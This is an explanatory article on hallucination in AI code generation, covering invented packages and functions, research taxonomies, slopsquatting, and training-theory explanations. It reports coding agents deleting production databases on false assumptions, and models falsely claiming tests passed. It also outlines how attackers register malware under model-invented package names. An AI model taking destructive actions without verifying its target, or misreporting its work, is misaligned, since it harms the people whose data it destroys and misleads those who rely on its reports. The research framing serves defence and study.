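# Hallucination in code generation: invented code, destructive commands and how language models produce them

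## What counts as a hallucination in code

Code hallucination occurs when a language model produces code, or a statement about code, that looks plausible but conflicts with the task, the facts or the project it belongs to. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants and coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. The term comes from research on generated prose, where it covers errors such as invented citations. In software the consequences can be more direct, because a machine executes the text. A made-up name may stop a program from starting, or lead a developer to install an attacker's code. If the model is wrong about which system a command will reach, running the command can erase a company's records.

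Two lines show how far apart the cases lie:

```
npm install dotenv-vault-lite
DELETE FROM customers;
```

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) included the name of a nonexistent JavaScript package in a request to DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model responded with a command to install the package using npm, the standard tool for fetching JavaScript packages from a public registry, along with a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models they tested went along with the same request.

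Suppose a DELETE statement in SQL, the language of most databases, removes every row from a table of customers. The table exists, the syntax is right, and the developer wanted to run the statement on staging, the copy of a system where engineers try changes first. If the open connection leads to production, the live system that customers use, the statement deletes the real records. Everything it refers to exists, and the only error is a false belief about where it will run, which may not appear anywhere in the text.

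### How a model writes code, and what an agent adds

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is the next-token distribution. The software around the model draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A whole program comes out of this loop one token at a time, so the probability of an output *y* of *n* tokens, given a prompt *x*, is a product:

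P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model scores each token by how well it fits the preceding text. Packages called dotenv-vault and dotenv-expand exist, and "-lite" is a common ending for a slimmed-down version, so "dotenv-vault-lite" fits well. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone has published that package, because no step of the generation loop checks the package registry. Settings such as temperature change the probability of choosing each token, but they don't add this check.

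A coding agent runs a language model in a loop. The model produces a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the result is added to the model's input as text, until the task is done. An agent can therefore check things that a model alone cannot, for example by trying an install and reading the error message. But the model's only information about the machine is the text it receives. The next command can take the database server's address into account if an earlier result included it. Without that address, the model can still produce a DELETE statement based on a folder named "staging" or a passing remark by the user that this is only a test.

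### Two ways of sorting the errors

In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors that models make when they write code for existing projects rather than isolated exercises. They presented the work in 2025 at ISSTA, a software testing conference. They had six models write ten solutions to each of 230 Python tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real code repositories. Two annotators compared the output for a tenth of the tasks with the reference solutions and drew up provisional categories. Three experienced Python programmers then labelled the rest and could propose new categories when no existing one fit.

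The models are old and mostly small, ranging from a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The figures below show what share of their hallucinations fell into each type, not how often current models hallucinate.

| Conflict with | Subcategory | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task (43.53%) | Functional requirement | 36.66% | Code ignores the time zone that the task specifies |
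| | Non-functional requirement | 6.86% | Code loads a file with an unsafe function where a safe one exists |
| Factual knowledge (31.91%) | Background knowledge | 8.82% | Wrong file structure for a published storage standard, OCFL |
| | Library knowledge | 2.68% | A framework for asynchronous work, used in an ordinary caching function |
| | API knowledge | 20.41% | `timedelta(year=1)`, though the function has no `year` parameter |
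| The project (24.56%) | Environment | 0.94% | A package, `_lfu_cache`, that the environment does not contain |
| | Dependency | 11.26% | `generate_default_schema()`, a near miss for the project's real function |
| | Non-code resource | 12.36% | A file path with an extra folder that does not exist |

(An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and parameters through which one piece of software calls another.)

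Made-up names appear in several rows. The parameter `year`, the package `_lfu_cache` and the function `generate_default_schema()` are in different rows only because the real ones should have been in a public library, the installed environment and the project's own code, respectively. The wrong database belongs in the last row. Zhang and colleagues divide non-code resources into data, configuration, assets and connections. Under connections, they mention operations that run on the wrong server or database, which could cause data leaks or security incidents. But they don't give a separate share for connections, and their models wrote functions for a test suite and did not operate anyone's database.

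The study proposes four causes:

- Training data quality. Public code contains misused calls, insecure habits, outdated documentation and descriptions that do not match the functions beneath them.
- Understanding of intention. Models follow patterns that were common in training at the expense of the particular request, as with the ignored time zone.
- Acquisition of knowledge. A library may have changed after training ended, or the model may never have learned a specialised standard such as OCFL.
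- Awareness of the repository. Models of the time could take in perhaps 8,000 or 12,000 tokens, and the computation grows with the square of the length, so most of a project stayed out of view.

This list is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues compiled it by reading failures, without varying one factor at a time. A single line can fit several causes. For example, `timedelta(year=1)` might come from bad examples in the training data or from a gap in what the model learned about that function.

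A similar exercise produced a different map. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, examined 3,120 programs by five models, among them GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks came from CoderEval, this time in Python and Java, and from HumanEval, a set of 164 self-contained Python exercises. They located 1,212 hallucinated passages and sorted them into three categories with 12 types:

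- Conflicts with the requirement (39.60%): wrong behaviour, and wrong data values or formats.
- Inconsistency within the code (25.50%): undefined variables, statements that run without effect, statements that never run, mixed-up libraries and fragmented logic.
- Conflicts with knowledge (34.90%): of libraries or the project, algorithms, computer theory, mathematics and natural science, and common sense.

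Both schemes adapt a division from research on prose, between conflicts with the input, with the context and with fact, but they define "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the surrounding project, including its files and servers. Liu and colleagues use it to mean the code that the user supplied or the model has just written, and they put facts about the project under knowledge, along with facts about public libraries. As a result, their scheme has no type for the environment in which code runs, and a connection to the wrong database would have to go under "library or project".

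By contrast, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed 60 papers and gave environment and dependency problems their own category, compatibility. It covers code that is logically correct but fails because a package is missing or a path is wrong. This category comes closer to describing the DELETE against production but still doesn't fit, because that command does its damage by running successfully.

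Liu and colleagues attribute 80.86% of hallucinated samples at least partly to the model itself, but their annotators used that label whenever the prompt showed no obvious flaw, so it is largely a catch-all. The 26.24% they attribute to missing domain knowledge is more informative because they tested that cause, though on a tiny scale. In a sample of tasks for the smallest model, they traced seven hallucinations about libraries or the project to missing knowledge. After they added relevant code from the repository to the prompts, two remained. The results for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, also suggest that missing knowledge matters. It produced the fewest hallucinations, but a larger share of them concerned libraries and the project than in any other model. Better reasoning seems to help a model follow the requirement it has been given, but it cannot supply a fact about a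 private project that the prompt leaves out.

### Where the definition is disputed

Researchers disagree about whether every bug is a hallucination. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, use a broad taxonomy that includes syntax errors, crashes, faulty logic, security holes and even code that is merely hard to maintain. Under this definition, anyone can identify a hallucination without speculating about what went on inside the model, but the word then means little more than "defect in code that a model wrote".

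For code to count as a hallucination, Liu and colleagues require an explicit conflict with an established fact that a reader can see without a chain of reasoning. In their example, a task defines a number sequence whose value at position 1 is 3. A program that sets this value to 1 counts as a hallucination because it directly contradicts the definition. Another program gets the definition right but fails because it tries to read a list item that it has not yet computed. Liu and colleagues call this a reasoning error.

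Dasu and colleagues offer a more practical test, which is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a boundary off by one passes the test because the algorithm is real and the fix is small. An import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` fails because no such module exists and the programmer has to replace the import. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They treat a hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and they liken a syntax error to a grammatical mistake.

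The measured rate of hallucination depends heavily on the definition. Of the 3,120 programs that Liu and colleagues examined, 1,962 (63%) contained an error, but only 1,134 (36%) contained a hallucination by their definition. Of the faulty programs, 899 had no hallucination. Another 71 programs contained a hallucination but no error, which can happen when the invented part is a useless statement. Anyone comparing rates from two studies needs to check which definition each one used.

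Some researchers add that a hallucination must be confident, but the field has not settled on this either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness. The condition is also hard to apply to code, because a model can express doubt in prose, but an import line reads the same whether the model strongly favored it or gave the alternatives nearly equal probability.

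The narrow definitions handle `dotenv-vault-lite` well but the DELETE badly. The statement contains no invented function, so it falls outside Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition, and a debugger would find nothing in it to fix. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it is a hallucination only if the user had written that the connection led to production, because treating it as staging would then contradict an established fact. Zhang and colleagues would include it as a connection conflict.

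Running a valid command on the wrong target seems worth counting as a hallucination, provided that the label refers to the false belief behind the command and not to the command itself. In both examples, the model lacked a fact and produced a plausible continuation when it should have checked or asked. A DELETE that the user asked for, on the database the user meant, is destructive but not a hallucination. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving these cases out, since human engineers make the same mistake and the usual remedies are narrower permissions and better backups in either case. After an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a startup, in April 2026, the company's founder emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

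### Three failures and what reveals them

In practice, asking what would expose an error is more useful than asking whether it is a hallucination. Three kinds of failure need separate treatment because they are exposed in different ways.

An invented reference is a package, function, option, table or column that the output names but that does not exist. Programmers can detect one by checking the package registry, the library's documentation, the project's code or the database's list of tables. Often they don't need to check, because the import or query fails with an error. But if an attacker has since registered a package under the invented name, the install succeeds and no error reveals the invention.

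A false assumption occurs when the model's output depends on an unverified, incorrect premise about the environment, such as which server a connection leads to, whether a backup exists, or whether two systems share the same storage. Looking up names does not help, because the code compiles, the table exists and the command reports success. Only querying the environment before the command runs reveals the error. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, `SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr();` returns the database name and the server's network address. The address is needed because staging and production copies often have the same name. Stronger models still make this mistake. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production database for a test one (Antipov, 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*).

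The remaining kind of failure is a false report, in which the model tells the user something untrue about what it did, what it found or what it can undo. For instance, it may say that all tests passed when it never ran them. The code may be fine. To find the error, someone has to compare the statement with an independent record, such as the command log or the current contents of the database. Dasu and colleagues found a similar problem in 43% of the hallucinations they collected, where the code would compile and run and only a comment or the explanation was wrong. Their models answered single requests and took no actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make false reports.

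An agent's explanation after an accident needs the same comparison. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that the founder's story depends heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable. The model produced the explanation the same way it produced the command, one plausible token after another. The provider's record can establish which volume was deleted and when, but not what the model had assumed.

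## Invented packages and functions

Package names are the best-measured case of code hallucination because researchers can look up whether a name exists in a registry. Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Both registries accept automated queries, so researchers can check thousands of names without running any code. No comparable record covers every function and parameter, and there is less evidence about them.

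### How researchers count invented packages

A typical study gives a model thousands of programming questions, extracts the package names from the answers and looks up each name in the registry. Extracting the names is harder than looking them up.

Researchers checking for invented packages can take names from install commands or import statements, but these names can differ even in correct code. For example, `pip install opencv-python` downloads a package from PyPI, and `import cv2` loads a module, a unit of code inside that package. If a researcher treats `cv2` as a package name and finds no such package, they will wrongly count a working program as a hallucination.

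Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, ran into several errors of this kind while building a detector for invented Python packages, which they tested on small models that run on developers' own machines. With the first version, the model failed to produce an answer free of flagged names on 55 of 70 prompts (79%), even after a retry. The detector was wrongly collecting abbreviations such as `np`, submodule names, and ordinary words such as "github" from the explanation around the code. The failure rate fell to 57% when Raj and Sahu restricted the extraction to code blocks, and to 30% after they added a table that matches 24 import names to their packages. These drops don't measure the effect of each error exactly, because the prompts changed somewhat between versions and the last step also fixed a software mismatch. Still, more than half the original failures disappeared when they repaired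 the detector.

Even the repaired version can flag correct code. The image library Pillow provides a module called `PIL`, and somebody has registered a separate package called `pil` on PyPI. The detector uses its table only when PyPI has no package of the given name, so it does not match `PIL` to Pillow. Instead, it checks the description of the `pil` package and flags it as suspicious. This one name accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered packages. Raj and Sahu present those 90 as low-quality lookalikes that models recommend, but some may be correct imports.

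If the package list is outdated, a real package looks invented when someone publishes it after the researcher downloads the list but before the model writes its answer. Standard modules, such as Python's `json`, can also inflate the count of invented packages because they come with the language and need no package from the registry. Conversely, an invented name that somebody has already registered looks real and is left out of the count.

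### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set the baseline for later work. The researchers generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples with 16 models. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The other half were tasks that Llama 2, an older open model, wrote from the descriptions of popular packages.

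Because import statements do not reliably identify packages, they left them out and collected names in three other ways:

- They searched each answer for install commands.
- They showed the model its own code and asked which packages it needed.
- They showed the model the original question and asked which packages would help.

They then compared the names with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

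The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. Many of the invented names recurred, so 205,474 were distinct. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Only 1,381 of the 76,313 Python packages that GPT-4 Turbo named came from install commands. Almost all the rest came from replies to a direct request for a list, and the instructions required each reply to begin with a package name, so the model had no good way to answer that the standard library was enough. Spracklen and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who gets an error about a missing package and asks what to install. That situation is realistic, but the developer would accept "nothing" as an answer. The figures are therefore better evidence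 of how often models invent packages when required to name some than of how often invented packages appear in ordinary code.

The 2024 gap between commercial and open models is more informative because all the models faced the same questions, but some of it may reflect the open models' size and compression rather than whether they were open. The open models had at most 34 billion parameters, apart from one that combines eight smaller networks, and Spracklen and colleagues ran them in quantized form, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They considered the effect on accuracy negligible, but Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, found large effects when they asked five small Qwen models to install packages for the Go language. On questions from Stack Overflow, reducing the smallest model to four bits per number raised its rate of invented packages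 from 41% to 96%. But the effects were inconsistent, and a larger model's rate fell from 34% to 10% on the same questions.

### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its fourth version, from November 2026, replaces the figures in all earlier versions.

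Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements, then looked up each name on PyPI or npm by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if every lookup failed to find it. Churilov also checked when each existing package was created, and counted its name as invented if that was after the model's answer.

Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were invented, and between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

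Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. They used old package lists and counted the import names of real packages as inventions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction reduced the number of mentions of invented packages from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were of packages that already existed, and 44 broke the registries' naming rules. The filter for standard modules removed no names. Churilov also reports that the stored data do not reproduce some of the earlier figures.

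The correction is a good reason to trust the fourth version more than the earlier ones, but nobody other than Churilov has checked it. Churilov wrote down the plan for the new lookups before making them, which left less room to choose a convenient method afterwards. But the plan was in a private repository, and only Churilov's own records support its date.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at about the level of the best commercial models of 2024, and that the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stands out. Separating the languages gives a less uniform picture. The table shows the share of named packages that did not exist, with the three commercial models of 2024 first:

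| Model | Year | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.95% | 2.67% |

JavaScript had the higher rate in 2024, but Python had the higher rate for every model in 2026. Taken at face value, these results show that newer models have improved on JavaScript but not on Python. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are harder to learn because they mix underscores, dots and dashes, and package names often differ from module names.

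But the two studies collected package names differently, which could account for some of the change. Import statements mostly name well-known packages, which should lower the rate of invented names, whereas asking a model for a list of packages encourages it to name obscure ones. The results for different types of prompt also suggest that the collection method matters. With few exceptions, the 2024 models invented more packages for Stack Overflow questions than for tasks written by Llama 2, while every model in Churilov's data did the opposite. A likely reason is that many Stack Overflow questions need no package, which matters only if the model has to name one anyway. The 2026 rates describe generated code better than the 2024 rates do, but the studies differ too much to show how much models have improved.

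The 2026 rates could also be too low or too high. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the training data of the newer models, which would lower the rates. Churilov's table of import names covers about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. The five models answered without tools, and Churilov did not test coding agents, which could correct some invented names by trying an install and reading the error.

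### Where the names come from

An invented name usually resembles something in the training data. Neither study had access to that data for most of its models, so the explanations below are based on patterns in the names.

Confusion between module and package names is one likely source of invented packages. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a library by its module name or an informal name, and a model trained on such text may put that name in an install command. Churilov proposes this as one reason different models invent the same packages, since their makers collect similar public text. All five models invented 104 names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Of these, 54 differ from the name of a real package by one character.

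Most invented names are less predictable than that. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model each. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Few of them can be simple misspellings.

Many names extend a convention that works elsewhere. One of Churilov's examples concerns OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that loads these two packages:

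```
@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http
@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger
```

The first exists and the second does not. Both follow the same pattern, in which "exporter" comes before a type of data and a destination. A model that has learned the pattern can fill it with new parts, and each part of the invented name is a real term in the field. The pattern cannot tell the model which combinations someone has published. (The part before the slash is a scope, a prefix that only its owner can publish under, so an outsider cannot register the missing package.)

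It is debatable whether some of the names are inventions. Four of the 16 npm names that all five models share begin with `@ember/`, the scope of a framework for building web applications. Ember provides modules under names such as `@ember/service` but ships them inside its main package, so importing one in an Ember application is correct, although installing it separately would be a mistake. These four names make up 148 of the 209 mentions in the shared npm set. Churilov removed import names of real packages only for Python, so the JavaScript count may include some correct code.

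When models invent Go packages, the inventions closely follow the language's conventions. Go programmers install packages by web address, often from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the Qwen models in Haque and colleagues' study invented such addresses. In the output the researchers examined in detail, more than half of the GitHub addresses did not respond. The models had learned that Go packages are usually hosted on GitHub, but not which projects exist there. The exact share of invented addresses is uncertain because the researchers only tested whether an address responded, and Go can sometimes install a package from an address that doesn't.

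Models also use package names from one programming language in code for another. Of the 76,489 invented Python package names in the 2024 study, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, and less than 1% belonged to packages in eight other registries combined.

Training data also goes out of date. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented packages more often, by about 10% on average, when the prompt concerned a question or package that had become popular in the previous year. This is consistent with models inventing more when a topic is rarer in their training data, although a package can become popular long after its release.

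Few of the invented Python names seem to be outdated memories of packages that existed during training and have since been deleted. Spracklen and colleagues expected many, but only 133 (0.17%) matched packages deleted from PyPI. These suggestions can still be dangerous, because registries often delete a package for containing malware.

### Functions, parameters and versions

The closest thing to a registry for functions is each library's documentation. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, used such documentation to build CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require a call to a particular function in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt contains the necessary imports and a comment describing the task, and stops just before the call.

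The researchers checked each answer by running the model's call on an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. A call fails if it leaves out a required argument or includes an unknown one. The test does not contact the cloud service, so a call that passes can still do the wrong thing.

Jain and colleagues also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They called a function rare if it appeared at most ten times and common if more than 100 times. GPT-4o, the strongest of the 12 models, wrote valid calls for 93.66% of common functions, 78.67% of those in between and 38.58% of rare ones. For CodeGemma-2B, a small model from Google, the figures were 79.51%, 26.67% and 4.49%.

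The small model came within 15 percentage points of GPT-4o on common functions. It almost always failed on rare ones, while GPT-4o was right more than a third of the time. GPT-4o solved 90.20% of the HumanEval exercises, which test general programming, so general skill evidently does not make up for having rarely seen an interface. A competent programmer could not guess the exact parameters of an unfamiliar cloud function either, and would look them up.

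Rare functions could also be newer or more complicated, so the link with frequency does not prove that rarity causes the errors. Jain and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by including functions of varied complexity in each group. Another of their tests supports lack of knowledge as the cause. When they gave a small model only the name of the right function, its share of valid calls rose from 41.80% to 52.73%. When they also gave it the list of parameters, the share reached 86.82%, so much of what the model lacked was the detail of the call. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

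A function can exist in one version of a library and not in another, so whether a call is invented depends on which version the user has installed. Pandas, a Python library for tables of data, once let programmers add rows with `DataFrame.append`. Version 2.0 removed that method in 2023, and programmers now use `pandas.concat` instead. Years of public code still contain the old call. A model that writes it is reproducing a method that once existed, and the program will run on an old installation of pandas but crash on a new one.

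This error differs from the invented parameter in `timedelta(year=1)`, which no version of Python has accepted. The training data contains many correct examples of the old pandas call, and seeing more of them would make the mistake more likely, because examples help only when they match the version in use. If the prompt does not mention the version, the model has to guess it, much as it would have to guess which database a connection leads to.

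### Slopsquatting

Calling a function that doesn't exist usually causes an error. An invented package name can do more harm, because anyone may be able to publish a package under that name. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, notes which of the packages they suggest don't exist, and publishes malware under one of those names. If a model later suggests that name and a developer installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. The attacker never has to contact the developer or interfere with the model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, credits the term to Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

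The attack depends on invented names that recur, and Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat an invented name when asked the same question again. Searching for names is also cheap. Churilov estimates that the 2026 study cost about $1,160 in model usage fees. The 104 shared names would be especially useful to an attacker, because registering one could reach users of all five models.

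*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, by the security researcher Lanyado, describes the best-known test. Models had recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist, so Lanyado uploaded a harmless, empty package under that name. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads of `huggingface-cli` in three months. He also found it in the installation instructions of a research project at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

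The number of downloads is uncertain. DeepLearning.AI's article *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that nobody knows whether generated code caused them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool called `huggingface-cli`, but it belongs to a package called `huggingface_hub`, so someone who knew the tool could have guessed the wrong package name without help from a model. The test shows that many people or automated systems will install a package under a plausible wrong name, but not how many got the name from a model.

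Churilov's study offers evidence on whether people register package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (about 1%) were in the registries about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an openly declared reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, some of which could be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name. The study did not compare these names with equally plausible ones that no model had suggested, so it cannot show that the hallucinations attracted the registrations.

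An accident made it possible to compare published and unpublished names. Churilov meant to share the list of names common to all models only with security teams, but uploaded it to a public repository on April 30, 2026, where it stayed until November. During that time, people registered about 1% of the names in each group. However, the published group was small, and the test could have detected only a rise from 1% to at least about 10.5%, so publication may still have had a modest effect.

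The models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously been used for malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries have removed the malicious packages, and npm has put placeholders under its 13 names. An attacker could still try to reuse a name that a registry leaves available.

Registries block some invented names. npm doesn't let outsiders publish under someone else's scope, and PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. Socket, a software security company, reviewed the 16 invented npm names that all five models produced and judged that 12 were open to registration. Lanyado found many invented names for Go and Microsoft's .NET platform that an attacker could not use because someone already owned the web address or prefix.

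Checking that a package exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered the invented name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues warn in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that the attacker can also add convincing documentation and a project page, which may mislead even a developer who checks.

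## Why training leaves models guessing

A language model that has learned nothing about a package or an option will more often write a plausible name than indicate that it lacks the information. Much of the reason is how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for the answers they want. Pretraining makes guesses likely, and the usual ways of grading answers afterwards do little to discourage them.

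### What pretraining rewards

At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the manual of a little-known program says "To turn off retries, set" and then names an option. The model has narrowed the name down to four equally likely candidates, which for simplicity are single tokens:

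```
no_retry    disable_retry    retry_off    skip_retry
```

If the model gives each of four possible option names a probability of 25%, the training penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.4, whichever name the manual contains. If it gives 96% to an admission of ignorance and 1% to each name, the penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Manuals almost never contain such an admission, so training favors spreading the probability evenly across the names.

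Giving the four names equal probability is a good prediction. But when the model writes a configuration file, the software picks one of the four at random, and that name is wrong three times out of four.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to using the same probabilities both to predict text and to generate it. Their example is a sentence about what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is helpful, but a model that generates such sentences freely will write mostly false ones.

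### Why generating is at least as hard as checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a general theorem. It shows that a base model that would do badly at judging whether a given output is valid must also generate errors.

They start by dividing all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judging test draws half its examples from valid training text and half at random from E. To use the language model as a judge, they accept an output if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model, the following then holds:

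err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test examples that the model misjudges. The letters stand for "Is it valid?"
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the outputs it accepts and the share of real text that consists of those outputs.

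The theorem assumes that the number of plausible outputs is finite and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training text to raise the rate. The result does not depend on the model's architecture or on whether it writes one token at a time.

The proof tracks how the model distributes probability across outputs. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many errors also generates them often. If the model rejects valid text, the probability that this text should have received must go to other outputs. Some may go to valid outputs that the model rejects, but these get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together. Some may go to outputs that the model accepts, and δ accounts for that excess. The rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid text and errors each make up half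 the test.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the accepted outputs as a group, scaling that group's probabilities down or up would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Training will usually make this adjustment if the model is flexible enough to allow it.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues get a more concrete result for arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data. Their main example is a birthday. In code, the name a maintainer chose for an option can be just as arbitrary. They use the singleton rate to estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong. This rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training divided by the number of training examples.

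Suppose ten documents each state one configuration option. Five describe option A, three describe B, one describes C and one describes D. Only C and D appear once, so the singleton rate is 2 out of 10 documents, or 20%, even though C and D are half of the four options.

The singleton rate is useful because, by an estimate of Alan Turing's, the share of samples seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next sample will be new. In the example, about 20% of further documents would describe an option missing from the training text. A base model that imitates such documents will also describe unfamiliar options about 20% of the time, and without a pattern to follow it will nearly always get them wrong.

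For arbitrary facts, with N training examples and sr as the singleton rate, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any one question. With only ten documents, the third term is far larger than 1, so the bound is uninformative. With 100 million documents, the same singleton rate of 20% and 1,000 wrong answers per question, the corrections are 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model would then err at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so an error rate much above 20% in this example would need another explanation.

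In this setting, "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, so a model could avoid errors by giving that answer for every option it had not seen. But the documents name those options, so the model would no longer match the documents, and δ would rise to about 20%. The bound would then fall below zero, which allows for a model that makes no errors.

The singleton result extends a 2023 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which covers text generated without a prompt and leaves out abstention. Under their theorem, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts seen once in the training data, minus small corrections. The theorem requires a regularity condition that rules out cases where a few unseen claims are far more likely to be true than the rest. Although their paper is titled "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the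 theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

### How much of this applies to code

Many names in code follow rules. If a library offers `get_user`, `delete_user` and `get_invoice`, a model can work out `delete_invoice` without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretrained models to hallucinate facts that follow rules. The singleton bound covers only arbitrary facts, so a model can do better on rule-based names than the singleton rate suggests. But code also contains arbitrary exceptions to its rules, which the bound does cover. The library's developers may have decided that nobody should delete an invoice, in which case a model that follows the rule invents a function.

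Names in code also tend to appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of research articles do too, in reference lists, on university pages and in indexes. They conclude that pretraining does not have to produce invented citations, and suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. A published package similarly has a registry page, installation instructions and, if it is popular, thousands of import lines. The singleton rate is therefore a weak explanation for invented package names, but a much better one for mistakes about an option mentioned in a single manual.

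Rarity is also linked to error in items that appear more than once. GPT-4o failed on most of the cloud functions that Jain and colleagues classed as rare, a group that included any function appearing up to ten times. A count of singletons would miss most of that difficulty.

A model can also err because it cannot use the relevant information. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, it must err at least half the time. A coding model has the same problem when a function is named `load_user` in one project and `fetch_user` in another, and the definition lies outside the text the model can take in. If the visible text is identical and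 the two projects are equally common, any model that has to pick a name will be wrong at least half the time.

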